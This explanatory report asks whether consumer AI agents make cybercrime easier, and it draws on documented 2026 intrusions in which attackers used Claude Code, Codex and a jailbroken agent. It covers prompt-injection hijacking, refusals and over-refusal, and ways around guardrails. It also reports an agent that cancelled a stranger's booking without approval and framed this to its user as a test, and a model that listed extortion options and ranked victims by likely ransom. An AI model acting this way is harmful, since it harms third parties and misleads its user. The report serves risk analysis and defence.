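# Do AI agents that act for their users make misuse more dangerous than ordinary consumer software does?

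## What is an AI agent, and what counts as misusing one?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which has learned from a vast amount of text to produce new text in response to the text it receives. Tools let the model send an email or run a program itself, as well as explain how to do so. Developers began using such agents in growing numbers in late 2023, after OpenAI gave developers a standard way to let its models call outside software. By 2026 several companies were selling agents to the general public or giving them away.

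Some people want illegal things done. Earlier consumer software left the planning and most of the skill to the user, so anyone who wanted to break into a computer had to learn how or pay someone who knew. An agent can take over part of that work, and criminals have already used agents in intrusions. Whether this makes misuse more dangerous than it was with ordinary software depends on what an agent does for its user and on which of the many alarming stories about agents involve misuse, since a good number don't.

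### How an agent works

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, distinguishes chatbots, which answer a user's questions, from agents, which take on a whole task and inspect files, execute commands and create or change documents along the way. Setting up an agent takes less than people tend to imagine. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* lists the ingredients as a language model, access to tools such as web search, and a set of instructions. The software that connects these parts, and usually gives the model some memory, is called a scaffold (or harness).

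Suppose a woman finds a roaming charge on her phone bill for a week she spent at home. She types that she wants the charge removed. The scaffold passes her sentence to the model, along with a list of the available tools and any standing instructions, for instance to ask before spending money. The model then writes a short text naming an action, such as searching her mailbox for the bill.

The model can't open a mailbox itself. The scaffold, an ordinary program, reads the model's text, runs the search, and adds the result to everything the model has received so far. It then calls the model again with this longer text, and the model picks the next action. The model might check her calendar, which shows a dentist's appointment in her home town in the middle of the disputed week. Next, the browser tool opens the phone company's complaints page, fills in the form, and submits it. The page returns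 an error because the form requires a customer number. The scaffold passes the error back to the model like any other result, and the model finds the number on the bill and tries again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of an action, or when the scaffold reaches a limit or a step that needs her permission.

She named an outcome but no method. She didn't need to know that the complaints form existed, and she didn't have to do anything when the submission failed, because a failure is just more text for the model to work from. The same is true when the user's goal is bad.

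These loops can now run for a long time. Johnston and colleagues analysed usage of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, and found that more than 10% of its users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Between the start and middle of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The task lengths are estimates, and the researchers are OpenAI employees and paid contractors working with OpenAI's data, but the direction of the trend is hard to doubt.

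### What the public can get

Coding agents, which are made to write and run programs, have the largest published user numbers. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the best known. Many of the newer users aren't programmers, so the name has become a little misleading. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and about a fifth of them were office workers producing reports, spreadsheets and contracts. That group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers.

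In July OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks. Less than two weeks later, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported a combined 10 million weekly users for both products, noting that the figure was OpenAI's own and did not count paying customers. The total had passed 35 million by the end of September, according to a report on the company's developer conference by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Part of that growth comes from counting two products instead of one. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the weekly users of all its products at 1.2 billion, so only about 3 percent of them use its agents. Most people with access to a chatbot have not yet taken up an agent, or at least not OpenAI's.

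Browser agents use websites much as a person does, by reading the page, clicking and typing. Public counts of their users are hard to find, and the category may be merging into general-purpose agents, which have browsing as one of several tools. In July 2026, OpenAI began phasing out its AI browser, Atlas, on the same day it launched ChatGPT Work, according to 董's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

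Other agents run on people's own machines. The most popular is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that appeared in November 2025 under the name ClawdBot. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) describes it as most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. He says it can manage the inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web, and send messages through WhatsApp, Signal or Teams. Its makers also designed it to act without waiting for a command, based on what it has stored about its owner. The project claimed more than three million users in April 2026, according to *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times, but nobody outside the project seems to have checked that figure.

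OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told AFP that he "purposefully didn't make it simpler" so that people would stop and read about the risks first. But people no longer need to install anything complicated or know what a command line is to use an agent. OpenClaw had iPhone and Android apps by the end of June, according to Hale's *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last* (2026), though early reviewers disliked them. In September, Meta released Muse, a consumer agent for trip planning, expenses and scheduling that Americans can use through WhatsApp. It drew over 500,000 users in its first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Decoder, and Meta acknowledged that OpenClaw had inspired much of the design.

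### Misuse, hijacking and damage nobody asked for

In this report, misuse means that a user intends harm and directs an agent to cause it. News coverage often confuses misuse with two other problems.

One is hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions where someone else's agent will read and follow them. Krebs describes an attack that began in January 2026, in which a stranger hijacked Cline, an AI coding assistant, this way. As a result, thousands of computers ended up running a copy of OpenClaw that their owners had never agreed to install.

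The other is damage that nobody asked for, where an agent pursues a legitimate goal by means its user did not intend. In August 2026 an Australian man asked his agent for a place in a sold-out gym class. It found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes for him weeks past the permitted limit (months, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026)). When he asked whether it could move him up a waitlist, it cancelled a stranger's place. Its message to him afterwards, reproduced in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), presented the cancellation as a test that had happened to work and had moved him from fourth place to third. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, responded with an advisory noting that the user had not explicitly approved the cancellation and that the agent could not undo it (ASD, 2026). The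 agency called this kind of behaviour specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal through a loophole.

If the man had told the agent to remove the stranger from the list, the same cancellation would have been misuse. The cases differ in what the user wanted, which is awkward because neither the gym nor the stranger could have seen that difference.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. ASD advises individuals to have a person review and approve what the agent does. This helps someone whose agent might delete the wrong files, but it doesn't stop a thief, who will approve every step. Giving an agent access to less of one's own data limits what a hijacker can take, but it doesn't help when the agent's owner is the one doing harm. So incidents of hijacking or accidental damage can't simply be counted as misuse. The gym case does bear on misuse in one respect,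 because the man only stated a wish in plain language and the agent supplied the knowledge of how the booking system worked. A user who had wanted the stranger gone would have needed no more skill than he did.

### Terms from computer security

The gym's booking system had a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do. It never checked whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it. An *exploit* is a program or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. An ordinary cancellation request was enough here, but writing an exploit for better-built software can take an expert weeks.

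A *patch* is a software change that removes a vulnerability. The operator of a website can patch it once for every customer. When a program runs on its users' own machines, each user must install the patch, and those who don't remain exposed to a flaw that the patch may have helped to publicise.

System owners also pay for *penetration tests*, in which a tester attacks the system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The work can look identical to a criminal attack until the tester writes a report instead of stealing something. This creates *dual-use requests*, which a defender and an attacker could both make in the same words. For example, a gym and a customer with a grudge against it could both ask someone to look for flaws in the gym's booking site.

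A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor and block its use. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter without the maker's oversight. The weights are the billions of numbers that the model acquired in training. A recent example is Muse Glimmer, a mid-sized model that Meta released in August 2026 under a licence with very few restrictions (Willison, 2026). Despite its name, it is separate from the Muse agent.

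People easily confuse this with where the *agent* runs. OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine, but in the gym case, as Willison records, the model behind it was Opus 4.6, Anthropic's hosted model. At each turn of the loop, the text went to a model under Anthropic's control, which sent back an action. The same scaffold could have called an open-weight model on the man's own computer, with no company in between. Good scaffolds are also becoming easy to get. OpenAI open-sourced the one behind Codex and ChatGPT Work in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026), in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*.

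*Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with an AI tool than with what they would realistically have used instead, such as a search engine, a forum, or a hacking program that someone else wrote. A professional tester would probably have found the gym's flaw quickly without an agent, so the agent gives them little uplift, but a gym-goer who can't program might not have managed it at all. Evidence that someone used an agent in a crime therefore isn't enough to tell how much the agent contributed.

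### Where a harmful task can be stopped

The user in the phone bill example could instead be someone who wants to get into a stranger's phone account. The agent would run the same loop, which can fail at several points.

The model may decline, which is a *refusal*. It can refuse at any step, because the scaffold calls the model again each time and the purpose of a task may only become clear partway through. Refusing too readily also harms legitimate users. An *over-refusal* is the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, the model might turn away a widow trying to close her late husband's phone account because her request looks much like the thief's.

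A *classifier* is a separate program that checks requests or outputs and can block them even when the model would not have refused. The provider can also act on the whole account by asking for proof of identity, looking for a pattern across weeks of use, or closing the account. All of these are *guardrails*, measures meant to stop a model or agent from helping with harm, and they sometimes fail.

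The task must then get past the target's own defences. The phone company may send a code to the real customer's handset and refuse to continue without it. After the gym incident, ASD recommended such defences to businesses, advising them to scan software for vulnerabilities and properly verify users' identities, on the assumption that agents will look for flaws quickly and in great numbers.

The number of these obstacles a wrongdoer faces depends a good deal on the model they choose. All of them can be in place with a hosted model. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no account for a provider to close, can leave out the classifier, and can retrain the model to refuse less. They still have to get past the code on the customer's handset.

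## What does an agent add to what ordinary software already allowed?

People without technical skill could commit computer crimes long before agents existed. They could run an attack program that someone else had written, pay a service to carry out the attack, or follow instructions they found with a search engine. An agent adds to the danger only to the extent that it goes beyond these options.

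Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace how the older tools spread. In the 1980s, a small number of skilled enthusiasts broke into company and government networks with programs they had built themselves. Many of the newcomers who arrived in the 1990s used programs made by others, often with little idea of how they worked, and experienced hackers called them "skids" (from "script kiddies"). Because the programs were hard to set up, people began selling help with using them. Sellers then found that they earned more by doing the technical work themselves and charging for the result, a business model known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Most cybercrime now uses code, website templates and fraud scripts that already circulate online.

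### Attacks for hire

The best-studied of these services are booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which send so much traffic to a website or home connection that it stops working. Booters have existed since at least 2005, according to *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), and customers could find them with an ordinary web search. About $20 buys a month of unlimited ten-minute attacks, each strong enough to knock a household or a school offline, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)*. Teenagers have used them to disrupt online exams, and gamers have used them to disconnect opponents. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that many customers wrongly think they are acting legally, and that police believe the customers are largely minors.

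Nobody has a firm count of booter attacks. Research based on leaked databases and test purchases puts them at hundreds of thousands a year, but the University of Cambridge (2019) gave a figure of 30,000 to 50,000 a day for the largest booter alone, which would make more than ten million a year. The lower estimate probably misses much of the market. NightmareStresser, a booter that the US Justice Department seized in September 2026, had more than 550,000 users, according to security experts cited in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026). In April 2026, police from 21 countries sent over 75,000 warnings to booter users (Security Affairs, *Operation PowerOFF*) after finding details of more than 3 million accounts in seized databases (Hackread, *Operation PowerOFF*). One person can hold several accounts, so the number of people is smaller.

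When the FBI seized 48 of the largest booters in December 2022, Vu and colleagues hosted the page that visitors to those sites then saw, and logged the visits. Only 2.28% of visits came through a proxy, a service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. By comparison, over 60% of transactions in the market for disguising the origin of cryptocurrency go through tools of this kind. People who don't even hide their address are probably not skilled hackers. The supply was also hard to cut off. About half of the seized booters came back under new addresses, typically within a day, and the effect on attacks worldwide lasted about six weeks at most.

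The skill barrier to this one crime had therefore mostly disappeared before language models arrived. But a booter can only flood a target with traffic, and it is usually too weak to take down a major site. It would not help someone get into a stranger's phone account.

### Where agents differ

Agents differ from these tools in six respects. Four of them raise the risk of misuse and two lower it.

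Customers of a booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, need only a target and a payment. An agent that takes requests in plain language extends that ease to tasks nobody has built a website for. How much this has helped criminals is disputed. Hughes and colleagues collected nearly 98,000 AI-related discussions from underground forums, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. Most members who benefited from AI coding tools could already program, and the tools saved them time. Novices found ready-made scripts more useful. One member warned that a user who can't read code "won't know what part of the code broke". In a further sample, up to July 2026, large numbers of forum members were adopting Anthropic's Claude for coding, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it.

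This forum evidence is the best available on what ordinary cybercriminals do with AI, but it has a gap. Novices go to forums for scripts and help, and a novice whose agent does the job has less reason to go there. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the gains were real, somebody would be selling tools and guides on the forums, and they found hardly any. That argument is persuasive about what criminals sell to one another, but weaker for people who never needed to buy anything.

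Older tools also did one thing each. Someone planning a crime with several stages had to join a group or buy from several suppliers, any of whom might cheat them. A single agent can write a letter, build a web page and sort through stolen files. According to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Rapid7, criminals already use AI for a similar mix of tasks, including forging documents, translating messages to victims and debugging code. They may not need specialised criminal products. When forum members advertised for a bot that could browse online marketplaces like a person, others generally told them to use legitimate companies' agents.

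Third, an agent can try something else when a step fails, as in the phone bill example, while conventional software repeats the step for as long as someone leaves it running. Months after police had shut down the booters, Vu and colleagues recorded one customer's system sending hundreds of requests a day for attacks on the same few victims, apparently without anyone noticing that the service was dead. With an agent to repair it, a script that stops working after its target changes can still be useful to a person who can't program. But the agent can only repair failures that it can detect. One forum member hesitated to use an AI-assisted attack because they couldn't tell whether it would have any effect.

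Pursuing many targets is the least novel of the four. Spammers and booter customers have done it for twenty years. Tailoring the work to each victim, such as by reading about a company before writing to its accounts department, still took a lot of effort, and agents can greatly reduce it. But more attempts don't bring proportionately more victims. Romance scammers on the forums complained that automated approaches had made people warier, and that some of the lonely people they used to target now talk to chatbots instead. Before 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion of agents running a whole criminal business, and the discussion they saw afterwards was mainly about agents doing dull administrative work and operating bots.

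However, an agent may refuse a request, whereas a script runs for whoever starts it. The people who ran booters were hardly stricter than a script. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Exploring the provision of online booter services* summarises interviews in which they claimed to provide legitimate network testing while acknowledging that customers attacked other people. Forum members have complained since late 2024 that ways around mainstream AI models' guardrails are hard to find and usually stop working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which they found slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add real friction for novices, even though a determined person gets past them.

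Refusals can't catch every misuse. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful page or file, is itself an ordinary email. The harm is in the page or file, which the model writing the email has no access to. The argument seems weaker against agents than against chatbots, because an agent that also builds the page has more evidence of misuse. It still holds whenever the user gives the agent only the innocent part of the job.

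Finally, the provider of a hosted model may be watching for misuse, while a person who runs a script at home has no provider to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor think that spotting abuse afterwards is much easier than correctly refusing a request when it arrives, since an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together. They add that fear of suspension or prosecution might deter people, but that when they wrote, there was no reliable evidence on how well monitoring works.

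A fair number of people who used booters, services that sell denial-of-service attacks, seem to have been easy to scare off. In 2017 and 2018 Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries rose, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped. The agency later set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered, so customers of these older services could also find themselves dealing with the police. Thieves who use stolen AI accounts are harder to deter, because suspending an account mainly punishes its owner. Rapid7 describes a growing trade in stolen accounts.

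### A simple model

The six differences pull in opposite directions, and a multiplication shows how they combine:

incidents = willing people × share able to try × targets per person × share not blocked × success rate

Plain language, versatility and self-repair mostly raise the share of people able to try. Automation raises the number of targets. Refusals and monitoring lower the share of attempts that get through, and victims' defences lower the success rate. All the figures in the table are invented.

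| Case | Willing people | Able to try | Targets each | Not blocked | Success rate | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools | 10,000 | 1% | 1 | 100% | 20% | 20 |
| Agents | 10,000 | 5% | 4 | 50% | 20% | 200 |
| Agents, with patching that halves success | 10,000 | 5% | 4 | 50% | 10% | 100 |
| Agents, with far stronger safeguards | 10,000 | 5% | 4 | 5% | 20% | 20 |
| Agents, with far stronger defences | 10,000 | 5% | 4 | 50% | 2% | 20 |

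If five times as many people can try, and each has four targets instead of one, attempts rise twentyfold. Even if safeguards stop half of them, incidents rise tenfold. If defenders also use the technology to patch faster and halve the success rate, the rise is fivefold. To get back to 20 incidents, improving only the safeguards would mean blocking 95% of attempts, and improving only the defences would mean cutting the success rate to 2%. Improving both is less demanding, since blocking 90% would be enough if the success rate were 10%.

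The result depends heavily on whom agents help. If Hughes and colleagues are right that the tools mainly benefit people who already have skills, the share able to try stays at 1%. With four targets each and half the attempts blocked, these people cause 40 incidents, double the old number. If newcomers do join in but are bad at it, the total is higher. For example, if the original 1% still succeed 20% of the time and the new 4% succeed only 5% of the time, each group causes 40 incidents, for a total of 80.

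Persistence, however, increases the number of incidents. A person whose agent refuses can ask again. If each attempt allows three independent tries at a safeguard that stops half of them, 87.5% of attempts eventually get through, and incidents reach 350. To block 95% of attempts under those conditions, the safeguard would have to stop about 98.3% of individual tries. Real tries aren't independent, because a provider can close the account after the first one, so monitoring is valuable as well as refusals.

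The formula leaves out the damage per incident, and it treats the number of willing people as fixed, although advertisements alone seem to have changed that number in Britain. It also assumes that everyone switches to agents, but a skilled person can return to the old script when an agent refuses. Safeguards on agents can therefore at best remove what agents added.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a much more detailed model of the same form, which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage for nine kinds of attack. It calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of the individual steps, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. This matters for agents that repair their own errors, because a modest improvement at every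 step can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack works. Suppose an attack has five steps (the numbers are again invented). If each step works 70% of the time, the whole attack works about 17% of the time, and if each works 80% of the time, it works about 33% of the time. The table keeps the success rate at 20%, so it may understate the danger from agents.

Murray and colleagues found that the AI of 2025 raised total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for the increase, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The estimates are shaky. Nine security experts supplied the judgements for one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller companies, and language models playing the part of experts did so for the rest. In the ransomware scenario, the two sets of probabilities were roughly the same, but the language models' estimates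 of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities. Those same factors produce the tenfold rise in the invented example, so disagreement about them does the most to weaken the risk estimates. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

### One more tool, or the missing expertise?

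Narayanan and Kapoor hold that an agent is one more general-purpose tool. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, which means it could still have large effects. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They want people to judge AI by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of tools people already have.

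Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is historical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recall that 15-year-olds were once able to take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also point to fuzzers, programs that anyone can download and that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Defenders had the same programs and better access to their own systems, and over time they gained more than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the change to AI to go smoothly. They grant that attackers, unlike companies, don't have to go through a slow adoption process, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies face real danger. They would strengthen those targets rather than rely on restricting the best models, because open-weight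 models catch up within a few months.

The opposing view is that agents supply expertise, and that a lack of expertise used to limit crime. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, says that AI has "democratized cybercrime". It argues that the work used to be split among groups, with one breaking into networks and selling the access, another writing the malicious software, and another taking the data out. If an agent can do most of each job, a person with a basic understanding of computers can in theory do what used to require all of these groups. On this view, comparing agents to fuzzers is misleading, because a fuzzer produces a list of crashes and it takes an expert to turn one into a break-in.

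Much of the disagreement is about whether expertise was ever the main limit on misuse. Hughes and colleagues think it mattered only marginally. They argue that the hard parts of a criminal business are turning the proceeds into usable money, managing customers and evading the police, and that scripts had already handled most of the technical work. Rapid7 takes a middle position, that AI doesn't replace criminals but speeds them up and lets a wider range of people do a given task.

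The booters are evidence for both sides. Cheap, easy attacks existed long before agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would stress. But when flooding attacks stopped requiring skill, very large numbers of people, many of them apparently teenagers, took them up. If agents do for break-ins and theft what booters did for flooding, the fact that older tools already existed is little reassurance. It is less certain that they can, because a break-in has more ways to fail and stolen data is worth little to someone who doesn't know how to sell it.

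The two positions lead to different predictions. If an agent is just another tool, the people caught misusing agents should mostly be those who were already offending or knew how to. They should commit familiar crimes somewhat faster, and well-defended targets should suffer little more than before. If agents supply missing expertise, police should start to trace intrusions that used to take a skilled group to people with no technical background and no criminal contacts. These people should also depend on the agent, so many of them should give up when it refuses.

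## Have unskilled people committed computer crimes with agents?

Unskilled people have committed computer crimes with agents. Three cases from 2026 are documented well enough to show what the offender could do alone, what the agent did for him, what he took and what he earned. In two of them, a man who seems to have had little skill broke into organisations that he would probably have struggled to enter without the agent. The third case, which got the most publicity, isn't an example, because the alleged ringleader had once carried out mock attacks for a security company. Newspapers nevertheless presented it as proof that anyone can now hack.

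### Fourteen companies and a résumé

In the first half of 2026, an intruder took over a server and used it to attack other people. Before cleaning the machine, the server's owner copied the intruder's working folder and gave it to friends at OALABS, a group of security researchers. The folder held logs of more than 1,000 agent sessions, mostly from Claude Code and a few from Codex. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* explains that the logs included the intruder's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning because the agents ran on the server.

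This is the best documented of the three cases because the logs record who did which part of the work. Investigators normally have to infer from the damage who committed a break-in and how.

The intruder wasn't a complete beginner. His copy of Claude Code came from a software developer's server, which someone, presumably him, had broken into on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later the whole server, including the agent, was running on a machine he controlled. His folder also contained archives of other stolen Claude installations, so he seems to have done this repeatedly. He evidently knew how to use a remote server, although according to the logs he had used Claude in that break-in too.

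The agent did most of the work in the attacks on companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave only a vague instruction. Claude then checked which of the target's services were reachable from the internet, identified likely vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, confirmed that they had worked and collected the data. After each success, it wrote a report in the style of a penetration test, with an estimate of what the data might be worth. The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies.

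OALABS concluded that the agent supplied expertise the man appeared to lack. That is reasonable, though his vague instructions don't prove it, since an expert who trusts a tool also types very little. The rest of his behaviour is stronger evidence. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile, and the request went into the same logs as the attacks. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. Technically skilled people can be careless too, but somebody with any experience of crime would be unlikely to share a résumé this way.

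It is harder to say how much he would have achieved without an agent. Some of the exploits targeted flaws that were already public, and a patient novice might have found ready-made scripts for a few of them. But a novice can't adapt such scripts, so he would probably have struggled to use them against fourteen companies.

Both products blocked some of his requests. Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, or about one for every hundred sessions, and in most cases he still got what he wanted. His requests looked much like a professional tester's, and both models were at least a generation old. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from what he had taken, which a legitimate tester has little reason to do. The OALABS researchers were also blocked several times while using Claude to build a program for reading the logs.

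Claude eventually gave him a list of options that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. In one session it also ranked the companies by how much ransom they might pay. The logs contain no confirmation that he collected any money. He could have sold something without telling Claude, though he told it nearly everything else.

### The Seoul arrests

On 26 October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal and internal records. The group had attacked more than 90 organisations since September 2025 and had used AI tools against 60 of them, according to *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), a Yonhap story in The Korea Times. The victims included hospitals, universities, golf clubs, private cram schools and subsidiaries of large companies. A funeral company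 lost 1.22 million records, and some of the cram schools' files were about children.

The Korean press treated the case as a turning point. The headline of 서울신문's *AI만 있으면 나도 해커” 대기업도 털렸다…“돈 안주면 개인정보 유출” 협박* (2026) begins, in translation, "With just AI, I'm a hacker too". 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, stressed that the offender had not studied information technology and had taught himself both hacking and AI. This was the first time Korean police had caught anyone for large-scale hacking with generative AI.

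The 32-year-old alleged ringleader had studied arts and sport, but 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that he also worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out simulated attacks. He told investigators that he had learned from YouTube videos and blogs, while Yonhap reports that he learned on the job. Either way, he had practised breaking into systems for about three years before the crimes began. Antipov (2026), in *8,2 млн записей, 90 организаций, 1 бывший пентестер*, more accurately calls him a former penetration tester.

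His earlier break-ins are better evidence of his ability than his employment history. Before he started using agents, he had already broken into about 30 organisations with the help of conventional software that scans websites for weaknesses. So the case can't show that an agent lets someone hack who couldn't before. It does tell us something about how agents affect a hacker's speed, because we can compare the same man's work before and after he started using them.

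At the end of August 2026 he also began using a coding agent and an autonomous penetration-testing system that officials believe hackers used against several Korean banks. According to the police figures that 何 relays, he then broke into 60 companies in 44 days, from 31 August to 13 October. The other 30 or so break-ins happened in the preceding year.

| Period | Days | Organisations breached | Per week |
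|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to 30 August 2026 | about 365 | about 30 | 0.6 |
| 31 August to 13 October 2026 | 44 | 60 | 9.5 |

The weekly rate rose roughly sixteenfold, though the figures behind that estimate are imprecise. If he began at the end of September 2025 instead of the beginning, and "more than 90" victims means 95, the increase was about thirteenfold.

Other things may have changed at the same time as the tools. The police have not said how many hours he worked, and he may well have worked more after seeing the new method succeed. He also had another year of practice. The figures count a golf club and a conglomerate's subsidiary as one victim each, so he may have got faster partly by picking easier targets. Recent break-ins leave fresher traces, so the police could have found nearly all of the 60 while missing some of the earlier ones. Only 15 organisations had reported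 damage when the police announced the case, so many victims may not have noticed anything.

These doubts are serious, but it would take many of them to explain a sixteenfold rise. If he had doubled his hours and the police had missed half of his earlier victims, a fourfold rise would still remain. Some of that would be due to the specialised testing system, which isn't an ordinary consumer product.

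The Seoul police argued that an attack on this scale used to take a hacking organisation and that one hacker had now managed it with AI. But there were seven suspects, and it isn't clear what the other six did. Some may have handled the extortion, which used Telegram and threatening emails.

The group demanded a total of 360 million won from 38 of the victims, an average of about 9.5 million won (several thousand dollars) each, but seems to have received almost nothing. Parzl (2026), in *KI-Hacker erbeutet 8,2 Millionen Datensätze für nur 210 Dollar*, reports a ransom of only 210 dollars. This must be the amount paid, since the demands were so much higher, and it would be less than a thousandth of the total demanded. The report appeared on a small German website and is weak evidence for such a striking number. The charges are consistent with it, though, since they include both extortion and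 attempted extortion, which suggests that somebody paid and others didn't.

### BabidiGhost

The strongest example of an unskilled offender came to light in November 2026. A French-speaking man who called himself BabidiGhost left the main folder of his server open to the internet, and the security company SOCRadar used it to reconstruct nine days of his work. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises the findings. The man gave 1,801 plain-language orders to an agent that someone had altered to refuse fewer requests. The agent went after more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland, including banks, insurers, betting sites and town halls.

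SOCRadar judged the attacker's skill to be low, and he couldn't find the files that his own agent had made, so he probably wasn't an expert hiding his ability. The agent wrote the exploits, the programs that searched for weaknesses and the scripts that stole the data.

BabidiGhost still had to work hard, with persistence in place of skill. He gave the agent 1,801 orders in nine days, about 200 a day, or roughly one every four minutes over a twelve-hour day. The agent sent around 5,800 requests to its model, a figure that news reports often gave as the number of orders. As in the phone bill example, one order could start several turns of the loop, and the average here was about three. The model refused 41 of the requests, or 0.7%.

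He hadn't built the agent either. It came from a French-speaking hacking collective that SOCRadar had documented in September, and he was the second person the company had seen using it. Like the script kiddies of the 1990s, he used a program someone else had written, but his could write other programs as he needed them. He also doesn't quite fit the missing-expertise view, which predicts outsiders with no criminal contacts, since he had at least found a criminal group's tools.

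Most of his attacks didn't breach their targets. Of the 14 targets SOCRadar studied closely, the agent breached two and partly breached three. Four resisted, and the other five saw only reconnaissance. SOCRadar presumably chose these 14 because something interesting had happened there, so the success rate across all 50 was probably lower. The agent found 49 addresses belonging to banks but couldn't reach any of them, because the banks accepted connections only from approved locations. It also failed to get past one-time login codes. It succeeded against a program that nobody had updated for years and a storage system with a weak administrator password.

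In a single successful theft, an attacker took the names, addresses, birth dates, national register numbers and bank account numbers of 1.2 million people from a poorly secured server used by a software company that serves Flemish recycling centres. According to Ancsy (2026), in *Több mint egymillió belga állampolgár személyes adatait lopta el egy amatőr hekker*, the files were unencrypted, and nothing separated one customer's data from another's. Secutec's *Hackersgroep Ghost Hunters steelt de persoonsgegevens van 1,2 miljoen Vlamingen* (2026), published by the Belgian security company that helped uncover the theft, counted 82 affected municipalities. The Brussels Times' *'Containergate': Belgian privacy group files lawsuit after Flemish recycling park hack* (2026) reports that an official list later raised the number to 142.

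Belgium's national cybersecurity centre considers it the biggest cyberattack in Flanders yet. Its size was due more to the supplier than to the attacker or his agent, because anyone who got into that server would have found the same files. The simple model in the previous section leaves out damage per incident. An amateur who rarely succeeds can still cause a great deal of harm if he tries enough systems and one of them holds a million people's records.

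The operation extended beyond those nine days. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), which is based on a second server, attributes the takeover of 1,093 servers and breaches of public bodies in four weeks to the same agent. Activity on the first server ended on 14 November, when someone revoked the key that gave the agent access to its model, which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent could do nothing without the model, and apparently neither could its user. Because there was a second server, though, it is hard to be sure that he stopped altogether.

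Part of the data went up for sale on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals trade. Nobody knows whether any of it sold, according to Federalna's *Veliki cyber napad u Belgiji* (2026), which cites Secutec.

### Campaigns by more capable people

Several other campaigns attracted as much attention, but they are weaker evidence about unskilled people.

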